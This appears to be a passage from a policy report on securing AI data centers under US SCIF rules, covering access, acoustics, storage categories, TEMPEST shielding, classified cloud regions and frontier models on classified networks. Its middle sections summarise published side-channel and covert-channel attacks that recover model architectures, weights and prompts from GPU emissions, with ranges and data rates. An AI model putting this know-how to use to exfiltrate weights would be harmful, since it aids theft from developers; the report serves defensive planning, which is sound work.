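When an entire building is the SCIF, access must be controlled at the building's perimeter. If a whole data center were a SCIF, its owner therefore could not leave the outer doors open to ordinary staff and check badges only at the data halls. The rule does not address a SCIF made up of several buildings with roads between them. The simplest way to comply on such a campus would be to control access at each building and treat the campus fence as security in depth.

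### Phones, laptops and storage devices

The Tech Spec sorts portable electronic devices into three levels of risk. Low-risk devices, such as calculators and receive-only radios, can neither record nor transmit, and the accrediting official may admit them without further measures. Medium-risk devices, such as tablets and phones that only make calls, have recording or transmitting features that can be physically disabled. High-risk devices include smartphones, cameras and anything with Wi-Fi or Bluetooth. Inside the United States, the official may admit a medium- or high-risk device only after measures have reduced its risk to low, and may admit high-risk devices for official business only if the government or a contractor owns them.

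In practice, many SCIFs keep personal devices out. Cofer and Rau tell designers to provide lockable cabinets outside the main entrance, at least ten feet from any equipment that processes unencrypted classified information. An agency that allows recording devices into its SCIFs must run a program to manage the risk. Its decision does not bind other agencies, so a contractor who works for two agencies may be allowed to bring a device into only one agency's SCIFs.

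The restrictions also cover memory sticks, computing devices and anything that connects by USB. These may matter more than phones to an AI company, because a portable drive can hold the weights of a large model, while a phone in a noisy data hall would pick up little conversation. But technicians who maintain servers may need laptops and test equipment that can record data. The owner would have to get these tools approved, track them, and probably keep them inside permanently.

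### Sound

Sound transmission class (STC) measures how well a wall or door blocks sound, and a higher number means better protection. The basic requirement for a SCIF is STC 45, at which a person outside can faintly hear loud speech but cannot understand it. Rooms with amplified sound, such as video conference rooms, need STC 50. At that level, very loud sounds like brass music or a radio at full volume are faint or inaudible outside.

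A technician tests the perimeter with instruments by closing all the doors, placing a loudspeaker six feet from the wall and four feet above the floor, and measuring at many points how much sound gets through. The accrediting official may also approve a test without instruments. Real walls tend to block less sound than laboratory samples, so DoD tells designers to choose walls and doors rated in the laboratory at least five points higher than they need. Cofer and Rau explain that small gaps cause much of the leakage, and that an opening of 1 percent around a door can let through up to half of the sound.

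The National Counterintelligence and Security Center describes the acoustic rules as protection against people inadvertently overhearing classified conversations, "not intended to protect against deliberate technical interception". They do not cover a spy using a sensitive microphone on the other side of the wall, or the sounds that computers make.

Under the 2010 ODNI standard, acoustic protection is for SCIFs where people need to discuss SCI, so a data hall may not need soundproofing. An owner could ask to have the data halls accredited as non-discussion areas and require technicians to discuss classified matters elsewhere.

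The Tech Spec is not entirely consistent on this point. Its chapter on sound sets STC 45 as the minimum for a SCIF perimeter and mentions no exceptions. Its chapter on construction exempts closed storage areas where no discussions take place from requirements for soundproofing and resistance to forced entry. The forced-entry exemption is hard to reconcile with ODNI's rule that every SCIF perimeter must be a barrier to forced entry, and with DoD's choice of Wall A for closed storage. The accrediting official would have to settle the question for each site. Because ODNI's standard ranks above the Tech Spec, an owner could reasonably argue for leaving out the soundproofing but would have a weak argument for leaving out a solid wall.

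### The storage category of a running server

ICD 705 covers processing as well as storage, so the rules clearly apply to a server that runs overnight in an unoccupied room. But none of the storage definitions mentions this case, and each category fits it somewhat imperfectly.

Closed storage seems unsuitable for an AI data center. Cofer and Rau explain that staff must lock away documents, hard drives and storage media when they are not in use, and DoD applies the rule to all classified equipment. Running a server constantly, so that it is always in use, probably doesn't exempt it. Closed storage is meant to ensure that someone who breaks in at night finds only locked containers, and in a data hall he would find working machines with unencrypted weights in their memory. The owner could put every rack inside an approved container, but each container would need openings for power, cooling and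 network cables.

A secure working area is also unsuitable, even for machines that hold weights only in temporary memory. Staff can process SCI there but not store it, and they must remove or destroy all of it whenever the area is unoccupied, so the machines could not keep running after everyone left.

Continuous operation is more plausible if the whole building is one SCIF with staff in it around the clock. But a few people in a control room could not watch every aisle, and an accrediting official might reasonably doubt that their presence counts as staffing the data halls.

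The remaining category is open storage, which ODNI's 2010 definition applies to facilities where SCI may be "openly stored and processed" without approved containers. That describes a hall of running servers quite well, so an accrediting official would probably choose this category unless the data center standard that NCSC has been drafting creates a new one.

On a fenced campus, the choice between open and closed storage would make little difference to construction, because open storage with security in depth has the same wall and the same 15-minute response as closed storage. The official's judgment of the fence matters more. If the official does not accept the outer layers as security in depth, the owner needs reinforced walls and guards who can reach any hall within five minutes.

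The category would also affect how projects share a building. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center expects open storage in compartmented areas only "in rare instances". But if the surrounding SCIF is accredited for open storage, a compartmented area inside it can be just a private office with access control on the door. An owner with several classified projects might therefore do better getting the whole building accredited for open storage and separating the projects with internal doors than building a stronger perimeter around each one.

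### Rules for people and rules that carry over to machines

The Tech Spec seems to be written mainly for offices, where people read and talk. It calls for entrance vestibules so that nobody can see in when the door opens, and for windows that block both sight and sound. It suggests turning computer screens away from doorways and fitting them with privacy filters. Telephones must not pick up conversations while the receiver is down, and an amplifier has to stop public address speakers from working as microphones. Like the sound ratings, these rules would add little protection to a data hall without windows, screens or classified conversation.

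The rules on entry apply to machines with little change, since solid walls, barred ducts, good locks and alarms protect a server as well as a filing cabinet. The limits on portable devices and the rules on cables also carry over. As far as possible, all telecommunications cables must enter through one opening. From there, staff must account for every cable, label it with its exact use, and disconnect and cap any unused fiber. These cable rules could be among the most valuable requirements in the Tech Spec for protecting model weights, because a single fiber running at 100 gigabits per second can carry a terabyte out of the building in 80 seconds.

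The owner must also list every outside connection to the systems that control power, cooling and lighting, including any that allow remote monitoring or control, and describe the measures against misuse. This requirement matters more in a data center than in an office, because an attacker who controlled the cooling could shut down the computers without entering the building.

DoD does not allow cameras inside the perimeter, or anywhere with a view into it, which makes sense where they might record documents and screens. But an AI company worried that a technician might swap a part or attach a device would probably want cameras above the racks, where there is little to read. The Tech Spec probably has the better rule for a data hall, because it lets the accrediting official approve video monitoring as part of an alarm system if the owner takes suitable countermeasures.

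## Measured emissions from computers and what shielding does about them

A locked and alarmed data hall can still leak information. Every working computer gives off radio waves, magnetic fields and sound, and sends small electrical disturbances back along its power cable. Researchers have used these signals to recover parts of AI models, mostly from single chips and at short range. The case for shielding an AI data center depends on whether those results also apply to a building full of chips, and on how much secret information a faint signal can reveal.

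### How computers leak information

A processor contains billions of switches that draw current when they flip. The amount of current depends on the operation and often on the numbers involved. Someone who measures the effects of that current can sometimes work out what the processor is doing.

A GPU's clocks produce steady radio signals, and the chip's workload makes them stronger or weaker, much as a voice changes the strength of an AM radio signal. Low-frequency magnetic fields come mainly from the GPU's power cable. *Turning GPU into an FM Radio* (Xiao, Feng and Han, 2026) puts the current in that cable at about 30 amperes. The cable's magnetic field rises and falls with the workload and fades within a short distance, but ordinary shielding does little to stop it.

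Leaked signals can travel much farther along metal conductors than through air. A power cord, telephone line or metal pipe may pick up a trace of the data and carry it out of the building. In 1960, British intelligence tried and failed to break a French diplomatic cipher. Peter Wright, a scientist at the security service MI5, then noticed a faint second signal in the encrypted traffic. This was the original text, which had leaked through the cipher machine onto the line.

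Sound can also leak data. *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?* (Maia, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier researchers who extracted cryptographic keys from audio and from power consumption. Malicious software can deliberately send data by varying a cooling fan's speed. In a data hall, thousands of other fans would probably drown out such sounds.

### Shielding, filtering, separation and distance

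During the Second World War, engineers at Bell Telephone Laboratories found that a machine the US Army used to encrypt teletype messages gave off readable signals. When Army officers wanted proof, the engineers set up their equipment in New York, about 80 feet across Varick Street from an Army cipher center, and recorded signals for about an hour. Three or four hours later, they had recovered about 75 percent of the text.

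Bell then found three kinds of leak. According to the website Cipher Machines and Cryptology, the radio emissions traveled at least half a mile and signals on the communication lines more than a mile. The magnetic fields reached only about 30 feet but were almost impossible to suppress. Bell proposed shielding the machine, filtering its power and signal lines, and masking the leaks with other signals.

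The Army rejected the modified machine, which Bell had enclosed so completely that it overheated and technicians could hardly reach the controls. Commanders were told instead to control a zone about 100 feet across around their equipment. The edge of that zone was only 50 feet from the machine, closer than Bell's listening post on Varick Street, so the Army accepted some risk in return for a usable machine. Enclosing racks of GPUs creates the same heat and maintenance problems on a much larger scale.

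TEMPEST specialists still use these measures. They also label equipment and cables that carry unencrypted classified data "red" and those that carry encrypted or unclassified data "black". Installers keep the two apart so that a red signal doesn't jump to a black cable that leaves the building. Fiber-optic cables help because they carry light and don't pick up electrical signals. On power lines, a filter lets the ordinary 60-hertz supply through and blocks faster variations that could carry data. It is less effective against slow changes in how much power a machine draws.

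### Inspectable space and the specialist's decision

Distance is often the cheapest protection if the owner controls the surrounding area. Inspectable space is the area around the equipment, including the floors above and below, where eavesdropping isn't practical or where the owner has the legal authority to find and remove someone who tries it. This space might reach the fence on a fenced campus but end at the SCIF's own wall in a shared office building.

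The TEMPEST specialist decides whether a SCIF needs shielding mainly by considering the strength of the signals at the edge of this space. Under the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's rules, the specialist also considers the threat, using a classified National Security Agency (NSA) list, and who occupies the neighboring buildings. A SCIF can therefore need shielding even if an identical one elsewhere does not. Compartmented areas inside a SCIF take on its TEMPEST requirements, so one review can cover several projects in a building.

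A company may never speak to the specialist who decides. A consultant at Adamo Security who has advised on hundreds of SCIF projects reports having communicated directly with only one such specialist, and says this distance is partly deliberate.

Britain has recently become more active in checking for emissions. The UK Ministry of Defence told suppliers in *Installation Design Oversight of Industry Sites* (2025) that officials may audit computer installations used for defense contracts. The audits cover signals that travel along wires as well as those that radiate.

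### Decibels and distance

Engineers measure shielding in decibels (dB):

reduction in dB = 20 × log₁₀ (field strength without the shield ÷ field strength with it)

Every 20 dB of shielding reduces field strength tenfold. A 40 dB shield cuts the field 100-fold, and a 100 dB shield cuts it 100,000-fold. The power an antenna receives is proportional to the square of the field strength, so a 40 dB shield cuts the power 10,000-fold.

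Distance also weakens the signal. Far enough from the source, in the far field, a radio wave's field strength is inversely proportional to distance. Moving a receiver from 1 meter to 100 meters weakens the signal by 40 dB. To match a 100 dB shield, the receiver would have to move from 1 meter to 100 kilometers. The reductions from shielding and distance add, so a 40 dB shield with a fence 100 meters away reduces the signal by about 80 dB compared with an unshielded machine at 1 meter.

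This rule is only approximate around real buildings, which absorb and reflect radio waves. It also doesn't apply to the magnetic field near a power cable, which fades faster.

### Foil walls and full enclosures

Builders sometimes treat the Tech Spec and a separate standard, NSA 94-106, as interchangeable, although they call for very different rooms. The Tech Spec shows a layer of metal foil inside the wall and gives no figure for how much it must block. NSA 94-106, which is not public, calls for a sealed metal enclosure with measured performance. In Compliance Magazine's *SCIF and Radio Frequency Secured Facility Design* compares them:

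| | Tech Spec foil barrier | NSA 94-106 enclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Walls, with 6 to 8 inches of foil turned onto the floor and ceiling | All six sides |
| Doors | Ordinary SCIF doors | Radio-shielded doors |
| Power lines | No filters required | Filters |
| Pipes and ducts | Mostly untreated | Shielded where they cross the enclosure |
| Required performance | None stated | Up to 100 dB, with requirements from 1 kHz to 10 GHz |

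According to the manufacturer's data, the foil product named in the Tech Spec provides less than 100 dB of attenuation at frequencies above 1.5 gigahertz (GHz). Those figures appear to come from a small sample mounted on a steel enclosure, under nearly ideal conditions. In a real wall, the screws that hold the second layer of drywall go through the foil, and each hole weakens the shielding. The foil may still be useful where the fence is far away. But expensive shielded doors add little to a foil room, because radio waves can still leave through the floor and ceiling.

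Davis Construction's *ICD 705 RF Shielding Requirements* tells owners that new guidelines will require at least 40 dB of shielding from 10 kHz to 10 GHz, but version 1.5.1 of the Tech Spec does not include that figure.

Openings are the hardest part of a full enclosure. Air and water have to pass through metal tubes too narrow for radio waves. At 10 GHz a wave is 3 centimeters long, and a square tube has to be less than about 1.5 centimeters wide to stop it. The security bars in a SCIF's large ducts are too far apart to block signals above roughly 1 GHz. An air-cooled data hall would need many small tubes in place of each large duct.

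### What researchers have recovered from AI chips

A model's architecture (the type, size and order of its layers) leaks most readily. Maia and colleagues placed a $3 magnetic sensor within millimeters of the power cable of an Nvidia Titan V, a desktop GPU. They identified the type of calculation with 96.8 percent accuracy and recovered the exact sequence of steps for 40 of 64 test networks. The signal revealed only the kind of operation the GPU was performing, not the values of the numbers, so it could not be used to recover the weights.

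*Peering Inside the Black-Box* (Xiao, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes ModelSpy, a system that recovered the architectures of AI models from several meters away by picking up radio waves near 5 GHz with a receiver that fits in a backpack. With the receiver 1 meter from the computer, ModelSpy identified layers with 97.6 percent accuracy and their settings, such as size, with 94.0 percent accuracy across five consumer GPUs. In tests of longer distances on one of those GPUs, accuracy on layers was about 87 percent at 5 meters but fell to 42.3 percent at 7 meters. A concrete wall made almost no difference to accuracy on layers and cut accuracy on settings only from 88.4 to 85.7 percent. When the GPU came from a different generation than the one used for training, accuracy on layers averaged 70.5 percent.

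Specialized AI chips also leak information. Researchers at NC State recovered a model's architecture and layer details from a TPU, a chip designed by Google, by placing a probe on top of it. An attacker would need access to the chip while it was running and a second device with the same specifications for comparison.

Weights are much harder to get. In *BarraCUDA* (2023), Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues put a probe close to the chips of two small Nvidia computers, of a kind built into products such as cameras and drones. They recovered 9,564 parameters (weights and related numbers) from a Jetson Nano and 316 from a Jetson Orin Nano, out of the millions in the network. According to the survey *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026), the work took about 15 million recordings over 10 days. Each weight then took five or six minutes of computing.

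At five minutes per weight, one computer would need about 9.5 million years to recover a model with a trillion weights. An attacker could divide the work, but a million computers would still need 9.5 years. Horvath and colleagues thought a state could afford to extract all of their small test network. That is plausible, but a frontier model is several orders of magnitude larger. They also expected data center GPUs to cost more to attack, because an attacker might need several probes to cover one chip.

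The methods are improving. *Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a small network on a Jetson Orin Nano. The attack typically needed 100,000 to 300,000 recordings, but combining several signals recovered one weight with little more than 10,000. The paper also attacked Tensor Cores, which the earlier study had not covered. These parts of a GPU do most of the computation in large AI models.

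Kraken then describes an attempt to read weights from a distance. The researchers pointed an antenna at an RTX 4090, a powerful desktop GPU, from 1 meter away through a sheet of glass. The GPU was running Llama 3.2 1B, a language model with about a billion weights. The researchers assumed they already knew seven weights in a group and looked for the eighth among 5,106 possible values. After 2 million recordings, the correct value ranked first in one test, fifth in another and twelfth in a third. This shows that some information about weights reaches an antenna 1 meter away. But Kraken calls the attack "not yet practical" and says metal shielding would stop it.

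Weights are most at risk of theft through emissions when a company has adapted a public model. Developers often do this by training a small set of extra weights, and a thief who already has the public model needs only those. A company with its own secret model has much more to lose, but its weights are harder to steal this way.

An attacker may also want the text that people send to a model. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) describes recovering prompts and answers from a Llama 3.2 model with a billion weights on a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap single-board computer. The attacker only had to be close to the device and listen. If an intelligence agency ran a model on SCI, the prompts could be classified, and protecting them might matter more than protecting the weights.

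### From one GPU to thousands

None of these experiments measured a rack or a hall of data center GPUs. The ModelSpy paper leaves models that run across several GPUs to future work and suggests that several antennas might separate the signals. Maia and colleagues easily isolated one GPU in a workstation with several, as long as the power cables were more than 7 millimeters apart, but their sensor was almost touching the cable. Outside a building, the signals from all the machines would mix.

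By a rough calculation, this could give the defender 57 dB of masking at no cost on a campus with 460,000 GPUs. When many sources emit unrelated signals, their combined field strength grows with the square root of their number. If all the GPUs were equally far from the antenna, the combined field from the others would be about 680 times as strong as the field from any one.

But in a large training run, thousands of GPUs do the same kind of calculation at the same time, so the pattern they share could become stronger outside the building. Signals from numbers that differ from chip to chip would still tend to mask each other. A large campus therefore probably hides a model's weights better than its architecture or the timing of its training run. GPUs near an outer wall would also be easier to pick out than those in the middle.

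The published experiments may also understate what a state can do. University researchers used modest equipment, while an intelligence service could spend years on one target with better antennas and secret methods. But metal server cases and racks would probably block part of the signal. Only measurements in real data halls could show which effect is larger.

### How much a signal can carry

In a side-channel attack, the eavesdropper gets only what the hardware happens to reveal. An attacker who has already put malicious software on a machine can use it to transmit data of their choice by varying the workload, even if the machine has no network connection. Security researchers call this a covert channel.

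Xiao and colleagues built MagWhisper, which sends data through the magnetic field of a GPU's power cable. It reached 133 bits per second, with fewer than 1.2 percent of the bits wrong. It worked through walls and from inside a Faraday cage, but only up to 35 centimeters away. An NSA 94-106 enclosure might block the signal better than an ordinary cage, since it has to block magnetic fields as well, though only down to 1 kHz. The same software also changed the GPU's radio emissions, which the researchers picked up 14 meters away at the same data rate, but shielding does block those emissions.

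A terabyte of weights is 8 trillion bits. The table compares it with a 256-bit encryption key and with a 10-kilobyte file, which might be enough to describe a model's architecture:

| Speed of the leak | 256-bit key | 10-kilobyte file | One terabyte of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 133 bits per second (MagWhisper) | 1.9 seconds | 10 minutes | 1,900 years |
| 1 kilobit per second | 0.26 seconds | 80 seconds | 250 years |
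| 1 megabit per second | Under 1 millisecond | 0.08 seconds | 93 days |

Transmission errors would do little to stop a key from leaking. At MagWhisper's error rate, a 256-bit key would arrive with about three wrong bits, and the software could send it several times so that the receiver could correct them.

Only a much faster leak would endanger weights, such as one megabit per second, which is about 7,500 times as fast as MagWhisper. An attacker who controlled 1,000 GPUs, each leaking at MagWhisper's rate, and could keep their signals separate might in theory send a terabyte in about two years, but by then the company would probably have replaced the model. Radio shielding therefore protects keys, architectures and short pieces of text much more than it protects bulk weights.

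### Whole campus or selected racks

Distance and noise are fairly good reasons not to shield a whole campus. If the fence is 300 meters from the nearest data hall, that is 50 times ModelSpy's published range of 6 meters, so the signal at the fence would be about 34 dB weaker than at 6 meters. The owner gets this protection from land that a campus needs anyway. A full NSA 94-106 enclosure around every hall would add much more protection, but the builder would have to treat every pipe, duct and cable that passed through it.

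Distance is a weaker defense against a patient attacker. A larger antenna collects more signal, and ModelSpy reached more than 10 meters in a preliminary test with a dish. An attacker can also average many recordings of the same calculation. In principle, 2,500 recordings make up for a signal that is 50 times weaker. ModelSpy needed an average of 0.12 seconds per recording, so this would take five minutes under perfect conditions. The many other machines running would make conditions at a real fence far from perfect, but AI models repeat the same calculations all day.

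The attacker may also get inside the fence. In the ModelSpy paper's scenario, someone posing as maintenance staff walks down a corridor with the receiver in a bag. Inspectable space protects a hall only if someone inspects it. Shielding the hall would defeat a receiver in the corridor, but not a probe or sensor inside the hall. The closest and most successful attacks on weights need that kind of access, so controlling who touches the machines matters more for protecting weights than shielding does.

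Shielding selected racks is easier to justify. The machines that create and store a company's encryption keys may fill only a few racks, and they produce little heat compared with GPUs. The SL5 Task Force's draft standard similarly includes shielded racks. Shielding these racks doesn't protect every copy of a key, because a GPU server has to decrypt the weights before it can use them and may need a key too. The company could limit the damage from a leaked key by giving each server its own short-lived key.

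Shielding the key racks also does not hide a model's architecture or its users' prompts, which leak from the GPUs. A company that wants to protect those has a stronger reason to shield whole halls, particularly where a public road or another tenant is close to the wall. On a campus with a distant fence and regular searches, the published evidence supports shielding the key racks first. Before paying for more shielding, the owner could run a known workload in a finished hall and measure the emissions that reach the outer wall and the fence.

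## Classified data centers and cloud regions already in operation

US agencies already process Top Secret material in large data centers, so accreditation can cover a building full of servers. It is less clear how large such a building can be, or how closely its computers resemble the ones that train AI models. The agencies publish little about these sites, so most of what is known comes from contract disputes, local news and the companies that sell the agencies computing services.

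### The NSA's Utah Data Center

The National Security Agency's Utah Data Center is on a National Guard base in Bluffdale, south of Salt Lake City. Project officials expected it to draw about 65 megawatts, according to The Register (2013), which put the cost at $1.4 billion, excluding the supercomputers. Other outlets gave totals between $1.2 billion and $1.7 billion. WYSU's *Amid Data Controversy, NSA Builds Its Biggest Data Farm* (2013) describes 1.5 million square feet of "top secret space", of which computers fill 100,000. Presumably most of the rest holds power and cooling equipment, storage and offices. *NSA Utah Data Center*, an entry in the industry directory Baxtel, lists four data halls of 25,000 square feet each.

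If WYSU's description is accurate, the NSA secured about 15 square feet of building for every square foot of computers. But "top secret space" is a reporter's phrase, not an accreditation category, and the NSA has not said whether the site is one SCIF or several. Unlike a company, the agency could accredit its own building.

The NSA picked Bluffdale over 37 other places because electricity was cheaper and land was easier to buy, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported. AI companies choose sites for much the same reasons. With the racks and cooling of the hypothetical one-gigawatt campus, Bluffdale's 65 megawatts would run about 415 racks and 30,000 GPUs, roughly a fifteenth of the campus's total.

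Between August 2012 and September 2013, the NSA data center had ten arc-fault failures, in which current leaves the wiring and jumps through the air, according to GCN (2013), citing the Wall Street Journal. Each failure did up to $100,000 of damage, and together they delayed the opening by a year. Government officials and contractors disagreed about the cause. A team from the Army Corps of Engineers, which managed the construction, found that the project had bypassed regular quality controls to save time, according to KSL's *Electrical failures confirmed at NSA data center*. Dice (2013) reported that some engineers wanted to replace the faulty parts of the backup power system, but their proposal got little support once officials saw that it would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The local utility studied its records and said the grid was not to blame. The NSA's spokeswoman told reporters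 that the failures "have been mitigated", according to KUNC.

None of the reported causes was a security rule, so the delay is weak evidence of how long accreditation takes. The shortcuts are more worrying, because an AI company would probably be in a greater hurry than the NSA was, and a builder who skips electrical checks to save time might also skip the wall inspections that accreditation depends on.

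### The CIA's cloud contract

In 2012 the CIA asked companies to build a cloud for all the intelligence agencies. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which rules on disputes over federal contracts, described the terms in its decision *IBM-U.S. Federal* (2013). The winner would install a copy of its public cloud on government premises, modify it where necessary, and operate it. It would have 270 days to get the system working, followed by four years of orders and options for five more. GAO gives a $600 million ceiling for the four-year base period, whereas the press usually reported that sum as covering ten years.

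The CIA chose Amazon Web Services (AWS) over IBM because it preferred Amazon's technology, although it calculated Amazon's price at $148 million and IBM's at $94 million. The CIA graded security only as pass or fail, and both companies passed, so security did not affect the choice between them.

IBM protested, partly because the CIA had relaxed a software requirement for Amazon. The CIA had originally required the winner to certify that it would try to keep any software it supplied free of viruses and other malicious code. After selecting Amazon, the CIA agreed to apply this only to software that Amazon had developed itself. GAO ruled that the change was material and unfair to IBM, but a federal judge overturned GAO's decision in October 2013, and Amazon kept the contract. Amazon's reluctance to certify all the software is understandable, since a commercial cloud contains a great deal of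 software that other companies wrote. The same problem, which thick walls do not solve, applies to the software built into an AI data center's chips, network switches and cooling controls.

The cloud began going live in August 2014, according to Fortune (2015), about ten months after the ruling. That is faster than the 12 to 18 months contractors often quote for accreditation alone, but the government supplied the premises and may have accredited them years earlier.

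Nextgov's *Daring Deal* (2014) quotes a senior CIA official as saying that the cloud "will be accredited and compliant with IC standards" and able to handle SCI. Amazon owns the hardware, and its engineers maintain it much as they do in the company's public data centers, though they presumably cannot send failed drives back to a commercial warehouse. This is probably the clearest public precedent for privately owned computers in an accredited space, but it covers only part of what an AI company would need, because the government owns the building and the data.

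The CIA replaced this arrangement in November 2020 with the Commercial Cloud Enterprise (C2E) contract. Washington Technology's *CIA makes awards for intelligence community's next massive cloud contract* (2020) names five winners (Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft and Oracle), which compete for orders over 15 years. A 2019 CIA briefing put the likely spending in the "tens of billions" of dollars. The agency later declined to tell C4ISRNET (2020) what the contract was worth, and it would not confirm the winners' names to reporters, according to Bloomberg Government's *CIA Awards Secretive Multibillion-Dollar Cloud Computing Deal*.

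The draft requirements for C2E covered unclassified, Secret and Top Secret work (Edwards, 2020), so a place on the contract did not mean a company had an accredited data center. In November 2020, Amazon was still the only provider approved at every level.

### Secret and Top Secret cloud regions

A cloud region is a group of data centers in one part of the country that customers can use as a single system. Amazon divides its regions into availability zones, which are physically separate so that a fire or power failure in one does not stop the others. The main classified offerings from the four largest providers are:

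| Provider and service | Opened or authorized | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Top Secret-East | 2014 | Top Secret |
| Amazon Secret Region | 2017 | Secret |
| Amazon Top Secret-West | 2021 | Top Secret |
| Microsoft Azure Government Top Secret | 2021 | Top Secret |
| Oracle's isolated national security regions | 2023 | Top Secret |
| Google Distributed Cloud, air-gapped version | 2024 | Secret and Top Secret |
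| Amazon Secret-West | 2025 | Secret |

Unlike the others, Google's product can be installed in customers' own facilities. The providers do not publish the addresses, floor area or power of their classified regions, so outsiders cannot tell whether Top Secret-East is larger than the Utah Data Center. Amazon says that Top Secret-West has several availability zones and is geographically separate from Top Secret-East, so even if the two regions together used several hundred megawatts, each perimeter might enclose only a fraction of that load.

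The companies also say more about the approval of their computers than of their buildings. AWS (2025) describes the data centers of Secret-West as "designed, built, accredited, and operated" to comply with Intelligence Community Directives, but the only directive it names is ICD 503, which governs the security of computer systems. In announcing Top Secret-West, AWS cites NIST's Special Publication 800-53, a general catalogue of security controls, which is not the SCIF standard either. The rule that any region handling SCI must be in an accredited SCIF is better evidence that the Top Secret regions are in SCIFs, but it does not apply to regions that handle only Secret information.

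In June 2026 Amazon opened a Secret cloud for defense contractors. Until then, Amazon says, contractors had to build and maintain their own computers for classified programs. They can now run their own classified work in a physically separate part of Amazon's infrastructure, which they reach from their existing secure rooms. Northrop Grumman was the first to use it. Washington Technology's *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry’s classified workloads* (2026) adds that Amazon also holds a large NSA cloud contract called "Wild and Stormy".

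An AI company could use this kind of service for a classified project without building its own facility. The service would not help with commercial model weights, because it accepts only classified work, and only up to the Secret level. But it shows that the government will let a private company run its own workloads in another company's approved facility, which is closer to an AI developer's situation than the CIA's contract was.

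Demand from the agencies has grown more slowly than the CIA hoped in 2014. Twelve years after the first region opened, Amazon says many intelligence workloads have not yet moved. It is offering agencies up to $1 billion in credits through October 2030 to move them. Top Secret regions may therefore be fairly small by commercial standards.

### Software updates across an air gap

Amazon's classified regions are air-gapped, meaning that they have no connection to the internet. Engineers can't simply push a new version of a program to them as they would to a public region. Providers do not publish their full procedures, but a transfer into an air-gapped system usually goes like this:

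1. Engineers outside build and test the update, then sign it with a cryptographic key so that any later change is detectable.
2. Software at the boundary scans the files for malicious code and rejects any type of file that it does not expect.
3. The files cross through a data diode, a device that physically allows traffic in only one direction, or a cleared employee carries them in on a disk.
4. Staff inside check the signature, try the update on a few machines and then install it on the rest.

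Little data leaves a classified region automatically. If an update crashes, the error logs may contain classified data, so someone has to review them before an engineer outside can see them. Without that review, a cleared engineer has to diagnose the fault inside the facility.

Public evidence on the resulting delay is patchy, and most of it comes from vendors. In 2014, when Amazon was making more than 200 improvements a year, CIA officials expected to receive its new products as the company released them. Later statements suggest that this was optimistic. AWS advertises a program that helps software companies deploy commercial products in classified settings "in months rather than years", which implies that years had been common. It also says approved partners can now get access to classified facilities in weeks. AWS says its software marketplace in the Secret Region opened with 170 products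 from 30 vendors; the public marketplace lists thousands.

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and Microsoft announced about 14 months later, in May 2024, that it had installed the model on an isolated Top Secret cloud. That is a long delay in a field where a leading model can be out of date within a year. Later models have probably arrived faster, because the hardware and approvals were already in place.

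An air gap suits a site that only runs finished models much better than one that trains them. The weights go in once, and after that only text needs to come out. A training site needs constant traffic in both directions, because researchers change the code every day and study the results. If the public is going to use the model, the finished weights also have to leave, so the company would need an outgoing channel large enough for terabytes of data, and a thief would look for such a channel.

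### Supercomputers at the weapons laboratories

Of the classified systems already in operation, nuclear weapons supercomputers are the most similar to AI training clusters. In both nuclear explosion simulations and model training, thousands of chips work on a single problem and constantly exchange results. The CIA's cloud is less similar because it ran many separate jobs for many customers. One of the CIA's test scenarios in 2012, which involved sorting 100 terabytes of data on thousands of ordinary servers, is also less like training than a nuclear simulation is.

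El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, is the best example. It went into service in early 2025, cost about $600 million, and has roughly 44,500 processors that combine a GPU with a conventional processor. It is liquid-cooled and draws about 30 megawatts at full load. So the government already operates tens of thousands of tightly connected AI-class chips in a classified building. A one-gigawatt campus would draw more than 30 times as much power.

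El Capitan is weaker evidence about SCIFs because much of its work involves Restricted Data, a legal category for information about nuclear weapons design. The Department of Energy protects this material under its own rules, not ICD 705. The two systems have similar aims, but El Capitan's approval doesn't show that an intelligence agency would accredit the same hall for SCI.

Livermore first ran El Capitan on an unclassified network, where outside engineers could help fix faults and scientists could do open research, and then moved it to classified work. Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico did the same with a smaller machine, Venado, in 2025. An AI company could likewise test its racks before closing the perimeter, so that fewer uncleared technicians would need to enter later. But anyone who wanted to plant a device would try to do so during the open period. The laboratories presumably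 think they can manage this risk, but a company worried about sabotage by a state might not.

The nuclear weapons complex is also moving some classified work to commercial clouds. In June 2026 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that runs the complex, opened a cloud with Amazon for Secret Restricted Data. NNSA (2026) calls it the first cloud approved to process such data across the whole organization. The cloud will host the agency's first projects under the Genesis Mission, a federal program to use AI in science. NNSA does not give the cloud's size.

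NVIDIA is working with the Energy Department on Solstice, a planned system at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. It would have 100,000 GPUs, more than twice as many processors as El Capitan. However, Argonne is not a weapons laboratory, and the department describes Solstice as a machine for scientific discovery, so it should not count as a precedent for classified data centers.

### Frontier models on classified networks

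Commercial AI models have been running on classified systems since at least 2024. Microsoft had already installed GPT-4 on one when Anthropic and the software company Palantir announced in November 2024 that the Claude models would be available to defense and intelligence agencies on an Amazon cloud approved for Secret data. In 2025 OpenAI put one of its reasoning models on the Venado supercomputer, where scientists from all three weapons laboratories could use it. In February 2026 OpenAI agreed to supply models for the Defense Department's classified networks.

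Intelligence agencies use such models for routine work. Dataquest reported that Tulsi Gabbard, as Director of National Intelligence, said a chatbot was in use across the intelligence agencies and that they could now run AI applications in Top Secret clouds. According to Amazon's account of a mid-2026 speech by CIA Director John Ratcliffe, analysts use language models to translate documents and look for hidden intelligence.

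These installations show that the weights of leading commercial models can be stored and used in accredited space. They did not need a large accredited campus, because running a model takes far less hardware than training one. A single rack of 72 modern GPUs may be enough to run a complete copy of a model.

Classified data centers do little to protect the weights from theft. The developer keeps the same weights, or very similar ones, in its commercial data centers, and a spy would target the least protected copy. Agencies install models on classified networks to protect analysts' questions and the documents they upload. To protect the weights, a company would have to secure every copy, including those that serve the public.

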